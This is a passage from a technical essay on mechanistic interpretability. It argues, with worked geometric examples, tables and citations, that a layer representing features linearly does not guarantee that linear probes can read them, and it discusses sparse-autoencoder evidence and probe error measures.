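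This repair is less useful than the one for weekdays. The vectors for "cat first" and "cat second" are parallel, so any linear probe responds ten times as strongly to the first as to the second. It can't return 1 for "cat second" and 0 for "cat first". A nonlinear readout might still do so by identifying the largest contribution, subtracting it and then identifying the next.

Elhage and colleagues had constructed a similar scheme for storing two numbers between 0 and 1, x and y, in a single number. In a ten-step version, the first decimal digit of the result is the first decimal digit of x, and the remaining digits store y. For x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, the result is 0.352. This is not a linear function of x and y, but it becomes one if the feature is "x rounded down to one decimal place" instead of x. Elhage and colleagues suspected that networks would rarely use such schemes. They estimated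 that even a three-step version would need 36 neurons to compress and decompress the numbers before it beat a linear method. The recurrent networks suggest that magnitude-based storage can still arise in training.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three language models represent the numbers in two-digit addition on a helix, a curve that goes round a circle while rising along a line. In its simplest form,

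h = n w + cos(2πn/T) u + sin(2πn/T) v

where T is the number of steps in one turn. If T is 10, then 27 and 37 are at the same angle but different heights. The number n alone doesn't satisfy the equation, but n, the cosine and the sine together do. If w is orthogonal to u and v, a probe along w can also read n exactly, even though the activations contain more than a multiple of w.

### Is the claim empty?

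Changing the list of features restored the equation every time, which suggests that some list might always make it hold. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as the features, and that even nonlinear schemes can look linear "with more exotic features".

Without limits on the choice of features, f(input) = Az holds for any network, trained or untrained, because two lists of features always satisfy it. One list treats each neuron's output as a feature, so A is the identity matrix and z is h. The other has a separate feature for every possible input, with the value 1 on that input and 0 elsewhere, and uses that input's activation vector as the feature's representation vector.

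One way to make the claim testable is to choose the features first, independently of the network. Garg and colleagues' definition of a feature allows this. For example, a researcher can propose "the day's number" as a feature and then discover that the network doesn't represent it linearly. But this tests only the proposed features, and an equation for the whole activation vector needs a complete list of them.

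Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, take another approach. They postulate that f(input) = Az holds for a list of m features with these properties:

- Feature values are never negative, and at most k are non-zero on any input.
- Every representation vector has length 1.
- For some fixed γ between 0 and 1, ‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every list v with at most 2k non-zero entries.

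The last condition prevents different k-sparse lists of feature values from producing the same activations. If two such lists gave the same h, their difference v would have at most 2k non-zero entries and Av would be 0, so v would have to be 0 too. Some readout can therefore recover z, though it need not be linear.

These conditions exclude the two lists of features that would otherwise always work. Treating neurons as features fails because nearly all of them are active at once. Having one feature per input fails when two texts have almost parallel activation vectors. The magnitude scheme also fails, because "cat first" and "cat second" would have the same vector once both were scaled to length 1.

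### When the list of features is unique

Peng and colleagues prove that if a list with these properties exists, and its values are varied enough, no other list is as economical. They call the features on it atomic. A rival list has m′ features, at most k′ of them active at once, and satisfies the same geometric conditions. If it reproduces every activation vector exactly, it must be the same list in a different order whenever any one of the following holds:

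- m′ = m and k′ = k.
- k′ < k.
- m′ < m and k′ < 2k.

So no alternative list of features can always use fewer active features, and a shorter list must use at least 2k on some inputs. Peng and colleagues compare this to designing a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a pavement might coin one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, they would then need to add a second word meaning "without the pavement", when the single word "tree" would have been enough.

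The proof starts with any k features, whose vectors span a k-dimensional subspace. Every activation vector in that subspace must also be a linear combination of at most k′ vectors from the rival list, and there are only finitely many such sets of vectors. If the feature values vary enough, finitely many smaller subspaces can't contain all these activation vectors, so one of these sets must span the whole subspace, which takes at least k vectors.

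When the two lists have the same m and k, their subspaces match one to one. If two sets of k features share only feature i, their subspaces meet in the line through a_i, and the matching subspaces meet in the line through one of the rival's vectors. These two vectors are equal because both have length 1 and feature values can't be negative. A further argument shows that whenever k′ < 2k, each a_i pairs with a different rival vector, so a rival with fewer vectors must have k′ ≥ 2k. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and provide checks in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

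The requirement that values vary enough is strict. Every set of k features must occur together on some inputs, and their combined values must not all fit within a finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces. Mutually exclusive features, such as features for two languages when a text can be in only one, don't meet this requirement. Ordinary yes/no features also fail when k is 2 or more, because whenever all the features in a set are active, their values are all ones, which gives only a single point.

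Features that imply each other are another common problem. Suppose that "pet" is active whenever "dog" is. Then for any positive number λ,

z_pet a_pet + z_dog a_dog = (z_pet + λz_dog) a_pet + z_dog (a_dog − λa_pet)

The right-hand side is also a valid decomposition once the new vector is rescaled to length 1. The new features are active on the same inputs as the old ones, but the vector for "dog" has changed. In such cases, the activations can be enough to determine when a feature is active but not what its vector is.

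The theorem partly answers the charge that the hypothesis is empty, because it shows that the choice of features can be tightly constrained if a suitable list of them exists. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not prove such a list exists, and that its conclusion is so strong that it might even count as evidence against the hypothesis.

### Tests with sparse autoencoders

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points can learn different features, and a broad feature in a small autoencoder may split into narrower features in a larger one. Both findings are surprising if there is one correct list of features, which sparse autoencoders had seemed to provide evidence for.

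Peng and colleagues explain it with a second theorem. Under their postulate, a well-trained sparse autoencoder that is too small to fit every feature still recovers the most common ones. It is guaranteed to find any feature whose frequency exceeds a constant multiple of the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features guaranteed to be found grows only with the square root of the autoencoder's size. In simulations, the autoencoders recovered a much larger share.

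The theory predicts that many features of a small autoencoder should reappear in every larger one, and that autoencoders trained on different texts should share features. To test this, Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector: Google's gemini-embedding-2, with 3,072 dimensions, and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, with 4,096. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on about 90 million texts, allowing 32 to 128 features to be active at once. They counted two feature vectors as a match if the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.7.

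In the autoencoders with 4,096 features, 72.6 per cent of the vectors for the Gemini model and 69.4 per cent of those for the Nemotron model had a match in all five larger autoencoders. When Peng and colleagues compared the features' values instead, the figures were 59.7 and 66.4 per cent. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their vectors. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, gave an overlap of at most 15 per cent and typically about 1 per cent, so similar data alone doesn't explain the overlap between autoencoders.

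The theory also predicts that broad features lost to splitting will return in larger autoencoders. A feature for the initial letter "a" behaved this way in the Gemini model. In an autoencoder with 512 features, it responded to 96 per cent of the test items beginning with "ab". With 2,048 features, the corresponding feature responded to only 24 per cent, because a separate "ab" feature responded to the others instead. With 131,072, the figure was back to 95 per cent. But the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller autoencoders use as many active features as the largest. Splitting may therefore result mainly from setting the limit on active features too low.

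Peng and colleagues think curved representations are also compatible with their theory. A date in late January might activate a "January" feature strongly and a "February" feature weakly, so dates through the year would trace a curve even if the features' vectors were unrelated. They report that small sets of autoencoder features reproduce curves for dates and colours.

These results make it harder to dismiss autoencoder features as accidents of training, but they are weaker evidence for the postulate itself. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is much closer than chance in thousands of dimensions but far from identical. The theory predicts that "many" features persist but gives no percentage, so it is unclear what result would have refuted it. Every sparse autoencoder represents activations as a sum of vectors, so comparing one with another doesn't test whether activations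 are built by addition or in some other way. Peng and colleagues tested only embeddings of whole texts, and suggest testing the residual stream next.

The tests also don't show that a linear probe could read the features. Each autoencoder computes weighted sums of the activations, then sets negative results to zero and keeps only the largest few. The last two steps are nonlinear and can remove interference that would remain in a linear probe's output.

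## What it means to recover a feature to within an error bound

The equation f(input) = Az describes how a layer builds its activations. It doesn't settle how accurately anyone can read a feature's value back out of them, so Garg and colleagues define that separately. Write x for an input, f(x) for its activation vector and z_i(x) for the value of feature i. A readout g recovers feature i within ε on a set of inputs S if

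|g(f(x)) − z_i(x)| < ε for every x in S

The left-hand side is the absolute error, so ε is in the feature's own units. For a feature that gives a year between 1900 and 2000, ε = 5 allows an error of almost five years either way. If we rescale the feature to run from −1 to 1, the equivalent bound is ε = 0.1. For a yes/no feature with values 0 and 1, a readout that ignores the activations and always returns 1/2 is off by exactly 1/2 on every input. This readout meets every bound above 1/2, so only bounds of 1/2 or less are informative.

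The bound must hold for every input in S, which makes it a worst-case requirement. A single input with an error of ε or more violates it, however rarely that input occurs.

Enlarging S can make the bound harder to meet, but never easier. The single neuron from earlier outputs h = z₁ − z₂ for two yes/no features. On the three inputs with at most one feature active, taking h when it is positive and 0 otherwise gives feature 1 exactly. If S also includes the input with both active, h no longer determines feature 1, so any readout from h is off by at least 1/2 on some input. Garg and colleagues take S in their theorems to be all k-sparse lists of feature values between −1 and 1, including combinations that may never occur in real text.

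The definition leaves g free, but the same g has to serve for the whole of S. If g can be any function at all, the only obstacle is lost information: two inputs with the same activation vector must have feature values less than 2ε apart. Such a g might be an enormous look-up table that no later layer could imitate. Garg and colleagues therefore also define a linear version, in which g is a weighted sum:

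|⟨b_i, f(x)⟩ − z_i(x)| < ε for every x in S

This is linear accessibility. For all m features together, the largest error over the features has to stay below ε on each input.

On the first three inputs to the single neuron, the best weighted sum for feature 1 is h/2, which is off by 1/2 on two of them. Adding a constant lowers the largest error to 1/4. The reading h/2 + 1/4 gives 1/4 when neither feature is present, 3/4 for feature 1 alone and −1/4 for feature 2 alone, so it is off by 1/4 on all three. The nonlinear rule has no error on these inputs.

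### Averages and the worst case

Experimenters usually report a probe's average error over a test set. Suppose the error is 0.02 on 990 of 1,000 inputs and 0.6 on the other ten. The mean error is (990 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.6)/1,000, or about 0.026, but the probe recovers the feature on all 1,000 inputs only for error bounds above 0.6.

A readout that ignores its input can also have a low mean error. If a yes/no feature is active on 1 per cent of inputs, always answering 0 gives a mean absolute error of 0.01, even though the error is 1 on every input that has the feature.

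The table adds a third readout that is always off by 0.1, too high on some inputs and too low on others. The feature is active on half of the inputs in the first column and on 1 per cent in the other two. The ten large errors in the first column occur on inputs where the feature is active and the probe reads 0.4.

| Measure | Ten large errors | Always 0 | Always off by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 0.026 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
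| R² | 0.984 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Accuracy with a threshold at 1/2 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| ε must exceed | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 |

The third readout is the only one that recovers the feature within a bound below 1/2, even though it has the largest mean error of the three and the same R² as always answering 0. Its R² is slightly negative because the rare feature's variance is only 0.0099, just below the readout's mean squared error of 0.01. A negative R² means that always guessing the average would have given a smaller squared error. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) reports negative values for control probes used to read a number from the wrong token, while probes at the right token had low mean errors and an R² close to 1.

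If every absolute error is below ε, the mean absolute error is too. The mean also limits how many inputs can have large errors. A mean of 0.026 allows at most 4.3 per cent of inputs to be off by 0.6 or more, but it doesn't show which inputs these are or cap their errors at 0.6.

Some formal definitions also use averages. Shi and colleagues count a feature as recoverable if a readout's R² is at least 1 minus a tolerance. They apply this to the single neuron, with two features that are independently active with probability p. The nonlinear rule has

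R² = 1 − p/(1 − p)

which is 0.99 when p is 0.01 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The rule is still wrong by 1 whenever both features are active. The best linear probe has an R² of 1/2 however small p is.

Lee and colleagues' definition allows any loss, as long as the average loss is within the tolerance. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average loss is 1 minus the accuracy. If the loss is 1 for any error of ε or more and 0 otherwise, and the tolerance is zero, their definition means recovery within ε on all inputs except a set of probability zero. The two approaches can therefore agree only at zero tolerance, which experimenters seldom use.

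The appropriate measure depends on what the probe's output will be used for. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) tested probes on the vectors that models assign to the integers from 0 to 999. It rounded each regression probe's output to the nearest integer and counted exact matches, so a prediction had to be within 1/2 of the true value. This is far stricter than requiring a high R². These integers have a standard deviation of about 289, so a probe with an R² of 0.998 has a typical error of about 13. If its errors were normally distributed, rounding would give the right integer only about 3 per cent of the time. In the experiment, a probe built on sine waves was consistently more accurate than the linear one, which contradicted an earlier conclusion that language models encode numbers linearly.

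### Classifying inputs and measuring values

If a probe recovers a yes/no feature to within some ε below 1/2, a threshold at 1/2 classifies every case correctly. The reading is less than ε when the feature is absent and more than 1 − ε when it is present, so the two cases fall on opposite sides of 1/2.

The reverse doesn't hold, because a threshold only needs the active inputs to score higher than the inactive ones. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, gives a condition that treats the two kinds of error separately. Suppose that readings of inactive features are at most e₀ in size, that active features have values of at least v, and that their readings are off by at most e₁. A threshold that separates them exists if

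e₀ < v − e₁

With v = 1, e₀ = 0.1 and e₁ = 0.8, a threshold of 0.15 separates active features from inactive ones. But the readout for an active feature can be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8, so it is useless for measuring the feature's value. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* studies the easier problem of finding which features are active.

Rescaling the scores can narrow the difference. Suppose a probe scores inactive inputs between −10 and −1 and active ones between 1 and 10. Dividing by 11 and adding 1/2 brings every reading within 0.41 of the true value, and no other scale and constant do better. More generally, if the scores are bounded and there is a gap between the two groups, then subtracting the gap's midpoint from every score, multiplying by a small enough positive number and adding 1/2 gives a probe that recovers the feature within some ε below 1/2. Getting a small ε is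 harder, because the scores within each group must also vary little compared with the gap.

Adding a constant to the weighted sum and then applying an increasing function, such as the σ of logistic regression, doesn't make the two groups easier to separate. Garg and colleagues point out that such a function preserves the order of the sums, so if its outputs separate the groups, the sums already did. These steps can still bring the readings closer to 0 and 1.

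### Three definitions from research on computation

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, asked how a layer could compute new yes/no features from features it receives in superposition. To do so, they had to decide what counts as having a feature available. They distinguish three kinds of "linear representation", all of which concern readouts and would be kinds of accessibility in Garg and colleagues' terms:

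- Weak linear representation: some probe vector b_i gives every input with the feature a higher score than every input without it.
- ε-linear representation: for every feature and every input in S, |⟨b_i, f(x)⟩ − z_i(x)| < ε, with a constant allowed in the reading.
- ReLU-linear representation: a ReLU follows each weighted sum, and the average length of the resulting error vector is less than ε. The error vector lists the errors for all m features, and its length is the square root of the sum of their squares.

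The second definition implies the first when ε is at most 1/2. It doesn't when ε is larger, because always outputting 1/2 would satisfy the second definition. The first implies the second only for some values of ε. If the gap between the two groups shrinks to zero, it doesn't imply the second for any ε below 1/2.

ReLU-linear representation, which Hänni and colleagues trace to Elhage and colleagues' toy models, doesn't fit into this order. In the single-neuron example, if each of the two features is active with probability 0.01, applying ReLU to h and to −h recovers the features with an average error length of only 0.00014. But neither feature is even weakly linear when S includes all four combinations, because two of them give h = 0.

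An ε-linear representation guarantees a ReLU-linear one with an error of up to √m × ε, where m is the number of features. For a million features and ε = 0.1, that bound is 100. If 25 features are active, estimating every feature as 0 gives an error of only 5, so the guarantee is useless at that scale.

Hänni and colleagues chose the ε-linear definition because it lets a later layer compute with the features. Suppose r₁ and r₂ are readings of two yes/no features, each within ε. One neuron can then compute whether both are active:

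ReLU(r₁ + r₂ − 1)

If the readings are exact, this equals 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise. If each reading is off by less than ε, the result is off by less than 2ε, so readings accurate to within 0.1 give a result accurate to within 0.2. Repeating the step over many layers can make the errors grow exponentially, so Hänni and colleagues add error-correcting layers to their networks.

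They also argue that weakly linear features can't always be combined in this way. In their example, two activations h₁ and h₂ each range from −1 to 1, and the features are whether h₁ is positive and whether h₂ is positive. Both features are separable, but there is no gap, since h₁ may be 0.001 on one input and −0.001 on another. Hänni and colleagues conclude that no layer of ReLU neurons can make "both are positive" linearly separable. The example doesn't support that conclusion, because three ReLU neurons are enough:

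ReLU(h₂) − ReLU(−h₂) − ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

This equals the smaller of h₁ and h₂, which is positive exactly when both are. Their argument does work for recovering values. A layer with finite weights turns a very small difference in its input into a small difference in its output, so it can't return almost 0 for one input and almost 1 for another that is arbitrarily close. So if there is no gap between inputs with the combined feature and inputs without it, the layer can't read the feature's value accurately, though it may still separate the two groups.

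### The same probe on different inputs

A probe can meet an error bound on the inputs used to train it and miss the bound on others. Suppose a neuron outputs z on plain statements and −z on negated ones, where z is 1 if some feature is present and 0 if not. A probe with weight 1 is exact on plain statements but off by 2 on negated statements that have the feature. With weight −1, the errors are reversed. No linear probe, even with a constant term, can keep the error below 1/2 on both kinds of statement, although the absolute value of the neuron's output always equals z.

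Something similar happens in trained models. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Linear probes could do well when trained and tested on each dataset separately, but they did worse on data unlike their training data, especially when answers were long. The information was still in the activations, but its relation to them had changed. According to *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026), probes often fail on closely related datasets, and negation or a new prompt format can be enough to make them fail. Kramár and colleagues found that their probes had difficulty with long prompts and with conversations of several turns.

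A probe can have the same AUROC on two sets of inputs even if it recovers the feature to within an error bound on only one of them. If its output is exact on the first set and 0.7 too high on every input in the second, its AUROC is 1 on both, but its error on the second set exceeds any bound below 0.7.

Narrow sets of text can also make a feature look easier to read than it is. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of a number in a text. With fixed prompt formats, R² was above 0.998 and the median error was 2.3 per cent of the number. The paper attributes this result to overfitting to the specific formats. On text from scientific papers, R² was 0.51 and the median error was 19 per cent, so half of the errors were at least that large. An error of 19 per cent is about a quarter of a unit on the logarithmic scale.

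A probe may also score lower on new data because the feature is harder to recover from that data. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Pranjal Garg (2026) trained transformers to pool the results of several studies without giving them the variation in true effects between studies. He probed for the logarithm of the studies' total precision, which depends on that hidden variation. When he changed the data so that sampling noise dominated, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the highest R² that any readout of the full input could reach also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47. The studies' sampling variances alone could give an R² of 0.01 before the change and 0.09 after it. The probe covered 78 per cent of the range between these lower and upper limits before the change and 82 per cent after it.

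This target isn't a feature in Garg and colleagues' sense, because the input doesn't determine its value. Inconsistent labels cause the same problem for ordinary features. If two identical texts are labeled 0 and 1, no readout can match both labels within 1/2.

### What a finite test can establish

One test input with an error of ε or more proves that the probe doesn't recover the feature within ε on S. The largest error in a test is worth reporting alongside the mean, because any bound the probe meets on S must be larger than that error. Adding test inputs can raise the largest error but not lower it.

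Passing a test proves much less. If a probe stays within ε on 1,000 inputs drawn independently at random from S, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of inputs drawn in the same way. In the earlier example, with 167 million patterns of active features, a probe could pass a test that drew patterns with equal probability and still fail on 500,000 of them. Ordinary text is a worse sample because it seldom contains unusual combinations of features.

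Simulations have a similar limit. Vompa bounds the probability of a large error instead of requiring success on every input. He ran 40,000 trials at each setting and compared theory with experiment only where at least 100 had failed, to keep the statistical uncertainty in the failure rate to about 10 per cent. The comparison therefore excludes failure rates below 0.25 per cent.

Showing that a bound holds for all of S requires either testing every input, which is feasible for the integers from 0 to 999, or proving the bound from known facts about how the layer computes its activations.

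Finite data can, however, rule out every linear probe. Choosing the weights and constant that minimise the largest error on a list of inputs is a linear programme, which computers can solve reliably. If even the best choice has an error of ε or more on some input, no linear probe recovers the feature within ε on any S that contains the list. A poor result from ridge or logistic regression doesn't prove this, because those methods minimise an average loss. The list usually needs more inputs than the probe has adjustable numbers, since otherwise some probe fits it perfectly. For the single neuron, where the probe has one weight and one constant, three inputs are enough to show that no linear probe can read feature 1 with a largest error below 1/4.

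## Why linear representation does not guarantee linear accessibility

If a layer builds its activations by adding feature vectors together, it seems natural that a weighted sum could take them apart again. Elhage and colleagues drew this inference when they listed the benefits of linear representation. A neuron in the next layer, they wrote, can select such a feature and have it "consistently excite or inhibit that neuron". The argument can be set out in four steps:

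1. The layer represents its features linearly, so h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_m a_m.
2. A neuron in the next layer starts with a weighted sum of the entries of h, and its weights can take any values.
3. If the weights are a_i, the sum rises by the same positive amount, ‖a_i‖², whenever z_i rises by 1 and the other features stay as they are.
4. Therefore a linear probe can read the value of feature i.

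Steps 1 and 2 are assumptions, and step 3 follows from them. Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3, which compares two inputs that differ only in feature i. A probe receives one input at a time, and the other features may have any values. Similarly, picking up a 4-kilogram cat always adds 4 kilograms to the reading on a bathroom scale, but you can't tell from a reading of 74 kilograms whether the person is holding a cat.

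Garg and colleagues quote the passage as an example of treating representation and accessibility as equivalent. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, complain that researchers routinely confuse the two. But Elhage and colleagues do warn elsewhere in their paper that a weighted sum picks up interference even when only one feature is active, and that the network must tolerate this or filter it out.

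### Interference

To find what a probe returns, substitute the sum for h and use the fact that inner products add up:

⟨b_i, h⟩ = ⟨b_i, Σ_j z_j a_j⟩ = Σ_j z_j ⟨b_i, a_j⟩

Separating the term for feature i from the rest gives

⟨b_i, h⟩ = z_i ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ + Σ_{j≠i} z_j ⟨b_i, a_j⟩

The terms with j ≠ i are the interference. Garg and colleagues call it positive when it inflates the reading and negative when it deflates it. Subtracting the true value z_i leaves the error:

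z_i (⟨b_i, a_i⟩ − 1) + Σ_{j≠i} z_j ⟨b_i, a_j⟩

The first part is a matter of scale and is zero if ⟨b_i, a_i⟩ = 1. The second part is zero on every input only if b_i is orthogonal to the representation vector of every other feature.

Positive and negative interference may cancel on a particular input. An error bound over all k-sparse inputs can't depend on this cancellation, because on some of them only features with positive interference are active, and on others only those with negative interference are active.

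### Three vectors at 120 degrees

The smallest layer in which the problem appears with more than one neuron has two neurons and three features. Let the features take values between 0 and 1, and let their representation vectors have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), a₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

Any two of these vectors have an inner product of −1/2, and the three add up to zero. That sum limits every linear probe. Suppose b is meant to read feature 1, and write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for its responses to the three vectors. Then

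r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = ⟨b, a₁ + a₂ + a₃⟩ = ⟨b, 0⟩ = 0

A perfect probe would have responses of 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1, so no perfect probe exists.

The same sum gives a lower bound on the largest error. When a single feature is active with value 1, the true value minus the reading is 1 − r₁ if that feature is feature 1, −r₂ if it is feature 2 and −r₃ if it is feature 3. These three errors add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/3 or more.

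On the three inputs where two features are active with value 1, the errors are 1 − r₁ − r₂, 1 − r₁ − r₃ and −r₂ − r₃. They add up to 2, so at least one is 2/3 or more.

The probe b = (2/3)a₁ reaches both limits. The table compares it with the more obvious choice, b = a₁.

| Active features, each with value 1 | True value of feature 1 | Reading with b = a₁ | Reading with b = (2/3)a₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
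| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 alone, or 3 alone | 0 | −0.5 | −0.33 |
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.67 |

These limits apply to probes without a constant term, as in Garg and colleagues' definition. Adding a constant term halves the limits to 1/6 and 1/3. The best constants are also 1/6 and 1/3, because a larger constant would make the error too large when no feature is active.

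The activations still contain enough information to recover z₁ exactly. If at most one feature is active, ReLU(⟨a₁, h⟩) equals z₁, because any interference is negative and ReLU removes it. Elhage and colleagues describe negative interference as harmless when only one feature is active, and observe that their toy networks tend to learn it rather than positive interference.

With two active features, an exact readout needs one more step. Compute all three scaled readings, s_j = (2/3)⟨a_j, h⟩. Working out the inner products gives

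s_j = z_j − (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)/3

so each reading is too low by the same amount, the average of the three values. At least one feature is inactive and none is negative, so the smallest of the three values is 0. Subtracting the smallest reading from the others therefore restores the true values:

z₁ = s₁ − min(s₁, s₂, s₃)

For values of 0.5, 0 and 0.8, the scaled readings are about 0.07, −0.43 and 0.37. Subtracting the smallest reading, −0.43, from each one recovers the original values. No linear probe can do the same, because taking a minimum is not a linear operation.

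This readout depends on sparsity. If all three features can be active at once, the values (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0) both give h = 0, and no readout, linear or nonlinear, can tell them apart.

Detection is easier. For yes/no features, the table shows that the reading ⟨a₁, h⟩ is above 0 exactly when feature 1 is present, so a threshold at 0 classifies every input correctly. The same threshold works for graded values if only one feature is active. It can fail when two are active. With z₁ = 0.2 and z₂ = 1, the reading is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is below the threshold even though feature 1 is active. If z₁ can be arbitrarily small, no other choice of weights and threshold solves this.

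Testing a linear classifier on only some combinations of features can hide its failures on others. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also used three features and two neurons, and trained classifiers to decide whether a feature's value was above 0.5. In the training data, features 1 and 2 occurred together, as did features 2 and 3, but features 1 and 3 never did. For feature 1, a linear classifier did well on the training combinations but failed badly when features 1 and 3 occurred together.

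The 120-degree vectors show how this can happen. If b's responses to features 1 and 2 are 1 and 0, its response to feature 3 must be −1, because the three vectors add up to zero. When features 1 and 2 are active, the probe outputs exactly z₁. When features 2 and 3 are active, it outputs −z₃, which is never above 0.5, so it still classifies feature 1 correctly. But when features 1 and 3 are active, it outputs z₁ − z₃. If z₁ is 0.9 and z₃ is 0.8, the output is 0.1, and the classifier wrongly puts feature 1 below 0.5.

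### Five vectors at 72 degrees

In the next example, even detection fails. It again has two neurons, but now five yes/no features, at most two of which are active at once. The feature vectors have length 1 and are spaced 72 degrees apart, in order, around a circle. Elhage and colleagues' toy network learned this pentagon for very sparse features.

There are 16 possible inputs: one with no active features, five with one and ten with two. Each input produces a different activation vector, so a look-up table from activation vectors to feature values makes no errors. The closest two vectors are 0.38 apart, so picking the nearest entry still gives the right answer as long as noise moves the activations by less than 0.19.

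The vectors next to a₁ are a₂ and a₅, and each has an inner product with a₁ of cos 72° = 0.309. For a₃ and a₄, on the far side of the circle, it is cos 144° = −0.809. A probe along a₁ therefore returns these readings:

| Active features | Is feature 1 active? | Reading with b = a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, or 1 and 5 | Yes | 1.309 |
| 1 | Yes | 1 |
| 2 and 5 | No | 0.618 |
| 2 alone, or 5 alone | No | 0.309 |
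| 1 and 3, or 1 and 4 | Yes | 0.191 |
| None | No | 0 |
| One of 2 and 5 with one of 3 and 4 | No | −0.5 |
| 3 alone, or 4 alone | No | −0.809 |
| 3 and 4 | No | −1.618 |

The probe for feature 1 gives a higher reading when features 2 and 5 are active than when features 1 and 3 are active, so no threshold can classify both cases correctly.

A probe pointing in some other direction might seem to offer a way out, but the symmetry of the pentagon rules it out. The line through a₁ is a mirror that swaps a₂ with a₅ and a₃ with a₄. When two mirror images are added, their sideways parts cancel and only a multiple of a₁ remains:

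a₂ + a₅ = 0.618 a₁ and a₃ + a₄ = −1.618 a₁

Take any probe vector b and let r = ⟨b, a₁⟩. Suppose that its reading is above some threshold t exactly when feature 1 is active. Three facts then conflict:

- With no active features the reading is 0, so t is at least 0.
- With features 2 and 5 active the reading is 0.618r, so t is at least 0.618r.
- With features 1 and 3 active, or 1 and 4, the reading is above t. The average of these two readings is r − 0.809r = 0.191r, so 0.191r is above t.

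The first and third facts make r positive, so 0.618r is larger than 0.191r, and t can't be both at least 0.618r and below 0.191r. The same argument applies to a probe that puts feature 1 below the threshold, since reversing the signs of b and t turns one kind of probe into the other. It also applies to the other four features, because rotating the pentagon by 72 degrees moves each feature to the next one's position.

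Adding a constant or applying σ can't create a threshold that the weighted sum lacks. Without a threshold, no error bound below 1/2 is possible, so even the best linear probe for feature 1 does no better in the worst case than always outputting 1/2.

Each feature still satisfies step 3 of the older inference. Switching on feature 1 always raises the reading along a₁ by exactly 1, but the starting level depends on which other features are active. For example, when feature 3 is already on, the reading rises from −0.809 to 0.191.

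For the same reason, steering (adding a vector to the activations during a run) can work perfectly where probing fails. Adding a₁ to the activation vector for feature 3 alone produces exactly the activation vector for features 1 and 3 together, so a later layer that used a look-up table would behave as if feature 1 were present.

Tests of additivity have this limitation too. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on a vision model. They computed its activation vectors for a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both, and found that the first two vectors added up to approximately the third. This is evidence that the model represents objects linearly. But the pentagon layer would pass the test with no error, so passing it does not show whether a linear probe can detect the elephant.

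This failure matters more in practice when features are often active together. A threshold of 0.8 along a₁ is right on 14 of the 16 inputs and misses feature 1 only when feature 3 or 4 is also active. If each feature is independently active on 1 per cent of inputs, the probe misses feature 1 on about 2 in 10,000 inputs. It might well have near-perfect accuracy on an ordinary test while missing about 2 per cent of the inputs that have the feature.

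It is also unclear how often trained models use such arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network with 30 neurons on 400 equally important features, and many of the features formed triangles, pentagons and other regular shapes. They thought there was a good chance that this geometry was at least partly specific to the toy model.

### Accessible but not linearly represented

The converse inference, from accessibility to representation, fails as well. The layer h = (z, z²) has already shown this for a feature with graded values, but for a yes/no feature z² equals z and the example collapses. Two yes/no features provide another. Let

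h = (z₁, z₁ XOR z₂)

where XOR ("exclusive or") is 1 if exactly one of the two features is active and 0 otherwise. A probe with weights (1, 0) reads z₁ without error. The four activation vectors are:

| z₁ | z₂ | h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) |

If the layer represented the two features linearly, its vector with both features on would be the sum of its vectors with each on alone, which is (1, 2), but it is (1, 0). Switching on feature 1 adds (1, 1) when feature 2 is off and (1, −1) when it is on, so feature 1 has no fixed representation vector. One neuron with weights (1, 0) still selects feature 1 in a single step, although Elhage and colleagues wrote that a network couldn't do this for a nonlinearly represented feature.

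A linear probe does worse on feature 2, which is active for (0, 1) and (1, 0) and inactive for (0, 0) and (1, 1). Each pair occupies opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the two pairs. The nonlinear readout |h₁ − h₂| recovers the feature exactly.

As with the circles and the helix, a different list of features restores the equation. If z₁ XOR z₂ counts as a feature in its own right, with value z₃, then

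h = z₁(1, 0) + z₃(0, 1)

and the layer represents features 1 and 3 linearly. Feature 2 is then no longer on the list, though anyone who knows z₁ and z₃ can work it out. The probe for z₁ works whichever list one uses. Whether language models compute XORs of this kind is an empirical question.

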